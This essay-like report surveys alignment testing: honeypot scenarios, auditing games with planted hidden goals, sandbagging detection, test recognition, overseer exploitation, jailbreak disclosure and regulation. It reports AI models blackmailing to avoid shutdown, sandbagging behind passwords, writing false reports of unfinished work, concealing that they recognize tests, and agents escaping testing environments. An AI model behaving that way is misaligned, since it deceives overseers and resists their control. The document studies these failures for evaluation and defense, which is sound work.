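Anthropic found an alignment counterpart to passing a static test. It involves honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's email that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

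Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to stop this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. The most direct was training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resists the temptation. They also trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot. A token is a word or part of a word.

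| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, where the AI resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, where the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods worked equally well on the honeypots, but not on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

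The same thing happened in a released product. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

Training on data unlike the test was not enough by itself. Claude drafted each answer in the advice conversations, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn the reasons for good behavior as well as see examples of it. Most of these experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

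Other results on how far alignment training carries over are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a case where it failed to carry over to realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones, before the later stages that teach a model to reason. The two copies ended up with similar alignment scores on those tests. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

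*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a counterexample. AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeatedly adjusted them to improve scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations.

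Training a model toward an alignment test may improve its alignment or only its score, and the developer can't tell which from that test. To find out, the developer needs another test that is unlike anything in the training data and that it hasn't used while developing the model.

### Auditing games

A held-out test can reveal misbehavior, but it can also miss misbehavior that is there. An auditing game helps estimate how likely that is. One team trains a hidden goal or habit into a model, and auditors look for it without being told what it is. Since the organizers know the answer, they can measure how often the auditors find it. The method resembles planting a hole in a safeguard to check whether a red team finds it.

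Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a model using a flawed reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Its objective became exploiting those flaws, and they trained it further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often a team would find other kinds of flaw.

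People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer, so developers have turned to AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

AuditBench is a larger collection of games, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made four versions of each behavior.

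The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. If any of the ten was right, the investigation counted as a success.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the audited model's internal activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools.

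The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that had tested its auditors only on the easiest group would have been far too confident in them.

Auditors also missed flaws when they had good evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditing agent mistook this for flattery even though it had summaries describing exactly that behavior. Another tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

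### False alarms

A useful auditing game also has to include models with nothing wrong with them, because an auditor who accuses every model will catch every bad one.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an auditor. The auditing team spent 160 staff hours on the five models without being allowed to train them.

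The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three normal models as sandbagging, along with one of the two sandbaggers, and missed the other. Given another 80 hours, in which they could train the models, they identified the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right.

Training removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Training on a single correct example of how to answer the questions restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer worried about sandbagging could therefore train every model this way, suspected or not, before measuring its capabilities.

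*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The sample was also small, and a method that catches only 40% of saboteurs would catch all three about 6% of the time.

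### What a clean audit shows

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has a flaw like those in AuditBench, and its auditors find nothing. If the auditors can detect 58% of such flaws, the calculation for unbroken defenses puts the chance that the model has no such flaw at about 70%. If they can detect 22%, the chance is only 56%.

Even these figures overstate how well the agent would audit a real model. The agent in AuditBench started from the correct premise that there was something to find and always gave ten guesses, so it never had to decide whether a model was clean. One set of models had been trained to be skeptical of proposals to regulate AI. When the agent investigated one version of these models through ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 1 of 16 investigations. It made 160 guesses in total, and someone auditing a real model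 would have no way to know which to believe.

Averages also hide large differences between flaws. In the same setting, the agent found an unusually strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. If this agent reported no flaws in a model, that would be good evidence that the model lacks that trait, but almost no evidence about its views on regulation.

A company can honestly report that auditors found no flaws of certain kinds in its model, and state what share of such flaws those auditors find when the flaws are planted. The claim that the model has no hidden goal is much broader, and it also requires a reason to think that any real flaw would resemble the planted ones.

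Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the flaws they planted may be easier to find than natural ones. They added each flaw with brief extra training, which tends to change a small, recognizable part of a model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues give reasons their results could err in either direction. Sandbagging that was trained in deliberately may be better hidden than sandbagging that arose by accident, but a password-controlled model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that reasons its way to sandbagging.

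Natural flaws exist. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that write convincing reports of work they haven't done. Some of these reports fooled an AI reviewer instructed to look for that kind of cheating. Auditors could practice on older models whose flaws came to light only after release. This would give more realistic results than planted flaws, as long as any AI auditor used hasn't already read about the older models' flaws.

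### Models that recognize a test

A language model can often tell when it is being tested and change its behavior, as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so its test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. An image classifier can't do this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model had realized it was being tested, and was much better at noticing this than earlier models.

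A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The researchers used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was in a test but did not say so. Because the translations could be wrong, the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

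Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as a check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Good behavior on a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognizes the test, and repeating the test won't help if the model recognizes every version. Recognition doesn't prove that the model is pretending, since a well-behaved model might recognize a test and act as it always would. Small details of a test can also affect the result. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

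Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognize. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before the honeypots became public, so the models couldn't have read about them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a January 2026 update that makes test conversations more realistic in Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. A report on an alignment test should state how often the model seemed to recognize the test, and whether it behaved worse when it didn't. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a 0% rate of bad behavior means that the model is aligned or that the test was obvious.

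### Deciding what counts as a failure

A robustness test measures whether an attack can change a model's behavior. Testing alignment also requires judging whether the behavior was right to begin with, and people disagree about that. A model that declines to tell a farmer how to poison rats might strike one person as principled and another as disobedient.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that tests of language models have this difficulty even when they are meant only to measure robustness. They also cite studies from 2024 in which the models that judge answers were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Current judges are probably more accurate, but they still need a definition to apply.

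Auditing games avoid part of the problem because the organizers know what they planted. But the model that Sheshadri and colleagues started with already had its own quirks. An auditor who reported one of those would have received no credit for finding a real flaw.

It helps to start with failures that everyone recognizes. Reporting that an email was sent when it wasn't is dishonest on any definition, and the server's records show whether it was sent. Developers can make strong claims about such failures while people still argue about harder cases.

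### When there is no attacker

Worst-case testing makes sense when somebody is looking for the worst case. Most users of an email assistant aren't trying to make it lie to them. A person may be trustworthy in daily life even if a clever fraudster could trick them into breaking a promise, and the same could be true of a model. Even FAR.AI, which has spent years breaking AI systems, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that an aligned model with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous.

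On this view, developers should check ordinary behavior by sampling ordinary tasks. If the company picks 3,000 real tasks at random and finds no false reports, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.1%, which is what its honesty claim requires. A contrived prompt that makes the assistant lie would not refute that claim. This approach is reasonable for mistakes that are individually harmless, but it is not enough where a single failure could be disastrous, because a sample of 3,000 could easily miss a rare failure.

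FAR.AI also argues that worst cases matter even when no outsider is attacking. Developers train many models by having a second system, the overseer, score their answers. Training then strengthens whatever earns a high score, including any trick that fools the overseer, even if the model doesn't intend to fool it. Researchers used similar training to produce the adversaries that beat KataGo.

Training is in effect an adaptive attack on the overseer, with a score after each of perhaps millions of attempts. If the overseer gives high scores to reports that convincingly present unfinished work as finished, the model will tend to learn to write them. The overseer therefore has to meet the stricter standard, even if the model's everyday behavior does not. Before relying on an overseer, a developer could train a model purely to get high scores from it and have people check whether the highest-scoring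 answers are any good.

The risk of exploitation depends on how a developer uses a learned overseer. In 2023 FAR.AI rated this risk high when the overseer's scores drive the training, and low to medium when a model only imitates examples or a tool only audits the finished model. These ratings were the organization's own judgment, not measurements.

FAR.AI notes that even a tool used only for auditing can come under optimization pressure if a developer uses it to decide whether to abandon a training run or change the settings. Suppose an audit catches 58% of flawed models, and a company discards each model that fails and trains another. If it goes through up to five flawed models, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%, assuming independent results. The company should therefore keep a second, different audit that plays no part in choosing the model, and use it only on the one it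 intends to release.

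## Making attack testing a normal requirement

Keeping a second audit in reserve, hiring people who might delay a launch, and using attacker-in-the-loop evaluation are all largely voluntary for companies. In attacker-in-the-loop evaluation, attackers see the results of their attempts and revise their attacks before anyone judges the claim. Conferences could require this evaluation for publication, developers for their own releases, government buyers for contracts, and legislatures for the right to sell a model. So far, none of them consistently requires it.

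### Research conferences

Most defenses first appear in research papers, so reviewers are often the first outsiders who could insist on a serious attack. Researchers have changed their habits before. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new image defenses included adaptive attacks, although many of the tests were poor.

The habit of attack testing did not carry over well to language models, partly for practical reasons. Someone with an image defense can run AutoAttack without tuning it, but no attack program for text is as dependable. A fixed collection of old jailbreaks takes little effort to run and gives a number that readers can compare with earlier papers. An author who breaks her own defense may also have nothing to publish.

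Reviewers can't always recognize a weak attack from its description. Those who accepted Sabre missed the bug that made it look robust. Even reviewers who suspect a problem may have little time to get it fixed. USENIX Security dropped major revisions for 2026 and now allows at most two weeks of supervised corrections, so its reviewers can no longer give authors several months to attack their own defense properly.

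Conferences could get better evidence without asking reviewers to attack the defenses themselves. They could require authors to submit each defense as a program that anyone can run, with a precise claim and a threat model. They could then post provisionally accepted defenses for two months and invite attacks, much as NIST did with candidate ciphers. If someone broke a defense, the conference would publish the attack alongside the paper and give the attacker credit for a publication. The defenders could keep their paper if they narrowed the claim to what had survived.

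People may not bother to attack an obscure defense, and then two months without a successful attack would not show that it works. The conference should therefore publish how many people tried to break each defense and for how long, and at a minimum run an AI agent against every one.

Some researchers think reviewers already ask too much. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* complains that reviewers ask about the few attacks a defense misses, whether it stops an attack published two weeks ago, and whether it works for other models and kinds of input. The post compares this to rejecting a deadbolt because a burglar could take the door off its hinges. It argues that researchers have little reason to spend a year on a defense that reviewers will reject when three months on an attack could produce an easy acceptance.

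Judging each paper by what it claims would answer much of this complaint. An attack from two weeks ago is a poor reason to reject a paper, but it is worth trying during an attack period. A defense for text needs no results on images unless the paper claims that it protects images too.

### What developers do now

Companies don't need a reviewer's approval to release a product, so their own rules determine much of the testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for a new model: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

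日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI runs automated attacks on its most advanced models again before public release, then publishes its safety results. Outside groups test the most capable models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In September, OpenAI had gone further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

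These reviews rightly put the burden of proof on the people who want to move a model forward. But OpenAI also sets the standard of proof and decides whether its own evidence meets it, and a rival's launch could tempt it to lower that standard. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has proposed common rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or how a developer would pass the check.

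In some cases, outside testers are getting deeper access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. SecureBio, the group whose biology tests appear in OpenAI's system card, also asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters, and has published some reports independently of the developers. Testing an unfiltered model shows what someone could do after breaking the safeguards, but how hard they are to break has to be tested separately.

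All of this remains voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, the leading developers, use outside assessments "where appropriate". More often, as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

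The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its outside testing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that OpenAI still got only a C+ in that category, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Shared standards

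When each company designs its own test, customers can't compare the results. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July 2026, is meant to be a common test. Under the standard, none of the leaderboard's 67 jailbreak techniques, in any known or easily discovered version or combination, should reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with weapons that could kill many people.

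Timm and colleagues deferred adaptive attacks to a later version, so a model that passes has only withstood a static test. If a model fails, it has weaknesses that competitors already know how to reduce, for instance with separate filters on inputs and outputs.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products, use it to decide which models and subjects to test further, and refer to it in international agreements. Purchasing seems the most promising use, because a government department can refuse to buy a model without waiting for a new law. The seller then has to supply the evidence. Sellers might advertise a pass as proof of security, but a contract could prevent this by stating that a pass only qualifies a model for an adaptive test.

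GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, has proposed a broader standard for one kind of harm. Its 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- **Comparable results (two recommendations).** Developers should report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, including how often they refuse harmless requests. They should also report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
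- **Separate reports for each product (one).** The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers, so one result per model is not enough.
- **Regular reassessment (two).** Developers should say how requirements will tighten as a model becomes more useful for biology, and how they update their assessment after new findings.
- **Access for scientists (two).** Vetted researchers should get access through special programs, with extra oversight if the model refuses less.

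The request to report how easily people can bypass a safeguard comes closest to requiring an adaptive attack. But if one company reports that its safeguard took three weeks to break and another reports three days, the difference may exist only because the second company hired better attackers. A common standard would also have to set the attackers' skill, access and budget.

GovAI's report also outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine results for the model, access controls and monitoring. Each level would indicate whether a product is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. A product could then be rated as adequately protected against a novice but not against a well-funded group.

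### Reporting a jailbreak

Testing before release won't find every flaw, so outsiders also need a safe way to report those they discover later. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, most AI companies don't offer one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

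Google's in-product feedback buttons let a user complain about one answer but not describe a method that produces many such answers. Google says that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, which supports their claim, at least for a known technique.

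OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. A researcher must first get into the program and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in Anthropic's case covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the other companies. Each company also grades the reports itself, using unpublished criteria. When a company announces that nobody in its program found a universal jailbreak, readers have to trust its grading, and a participant who disagrees may be legally unable to say so.

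Researchers who stay outside these programs usually violate the company's terms of use when they test a model for harmful answers. Many software companies promise not to punish people who look for security flaws in good faith, a protection known as safe harbor, but these promises may not cover jailbreaks. Companies also have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

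A researcher who finds a jailbreak needs a program that accepts jailbreaks and has terms she is willing to sign. High rewards for ordinary security flaws don't meet that need, even when they are as large as OpenAI's newly raised top bug bounty of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

Anthropic has shown that more open terms are possible. After the dispute over Fable 5, it started a cybersecurity jailbreak program that anyone can join without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Participants can warn other companies, and they can publish their findings once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. The program pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

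Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask every leading developer to make four changes now:

- Nondisclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a waiting period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected companies.
- Companies should publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
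- Reporting programs should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and repairs with each other, and say how much they share.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept and grade reports, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and allow publication after a limited period for repairs. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

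Jailbreaks may be harder to handle this way than software bugs. A company can block the reported wording but leave close variants working, and then even a general description could help an attacker. Before agreeing to publication, the clearinghouse could have someone rewrite the attack and try it on the repaired model. Its statistics on repair times would also be useful in safety cases, which often assume a developer can fix a failure within a certain time.

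### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

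Requiring a company to publish a framework does not require it to test its safeguards against attacks. California's law does require the framework to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its safeguards, and it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, because one that falsely claimed to test against adaptive attackers could get into legal trouble, while one that promised only static tests and ran them would have kept its word.

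The Illinois audits could achieve more, depending on what the auditors do. If they only check that a company followed its own framework, they will learn little about whether its safeguards work. To find that out, they would need to give skilled attackers enough time to try to break the safeguards.

European law comes closest to requiring attack testing. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to conduct and document adversarial testing, using methods that reflect the state of the art. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking. It also calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Neither document expressly requires that attackers be able to see their results and revise their attacks. A regulator could reasonably treat such testing as part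 of the state of the art, but a company could argue that testing against a large collection of known jailbreaks is enough.

Lawmakers could close this gap with a fairly short rule requiring developers to state each important safeguard claim and its threat model, and to have the claim tested before release by independent attackers who can see the results of their attacks. One strict jurisdiction might change practice elsewhere, because companies tend to write one set of procedures for several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models regulated by either California or the EU.

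Some companies say they would welcome more regulation. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

Without clear rules, officials act after something has gone wrong. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials who doubted Fable's safeguards improvised and passed on their concerns informally. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. A law could give officials an option short of forcing a company to withdraw its product, such as ordering approved attackers to re-test a disputed safeguard within a few days.

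### Obstacles

Attack testing costs money, which small companies and university groups may not have. If the amount of testing required depends on the possible harm, a student with a new filter needs to run only an automated adaptive attack. A dangerous model would need testing by expert teams, but they cost little compared with training the model. According to a summary by UK AISI, France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first decide which results would affect a decision. A regulator could apply this by waiving any test whose result wouldn't change whether the developer releases the model.

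Skilled attackers may be harder to find than money. Automating routine attacks can give people more time to try unusual ideas. Open reporting programs and credit for published breaks would also help newcomers build a track record. Governments have begun to share methods. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for outside evaluators.

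Publishing attacks can help criminals, but readers can't judge a test if everything about it is secret. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withhold details of jailbreaks that could enable misuse or spoil future tests. A second evaluator could receive those details in confidence and confirm that the attacks were real and varied. The public report would then give the attackers' budget, the kinds of attack they tried and the results, but no working prompts.

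Companies that choose their own testers can avoid the toughest ones, and a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. This would make testers less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry if its own forum assigned the work. An independent panel should assign testers to products, and the testers should be able to publish their findings even if the company objects.

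Developers can also train their models against any fixed test. NIST has started to evaluate models on data that developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. FAR.AI likewise withheld some of its attacks. A hidden test can lose this protection after one use, because a closed model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can record the test. Evaluators would need either new attacks for each round or a contract that bars the developer from training on their inputs.

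Adaptive attackers routinely produce new attacks, but a company can still train its model too narrowly against one attacker, as may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-Red. A lasting standard should therefore specify the attackers' knowledge, budget and past successes, and let them choose their attacks.
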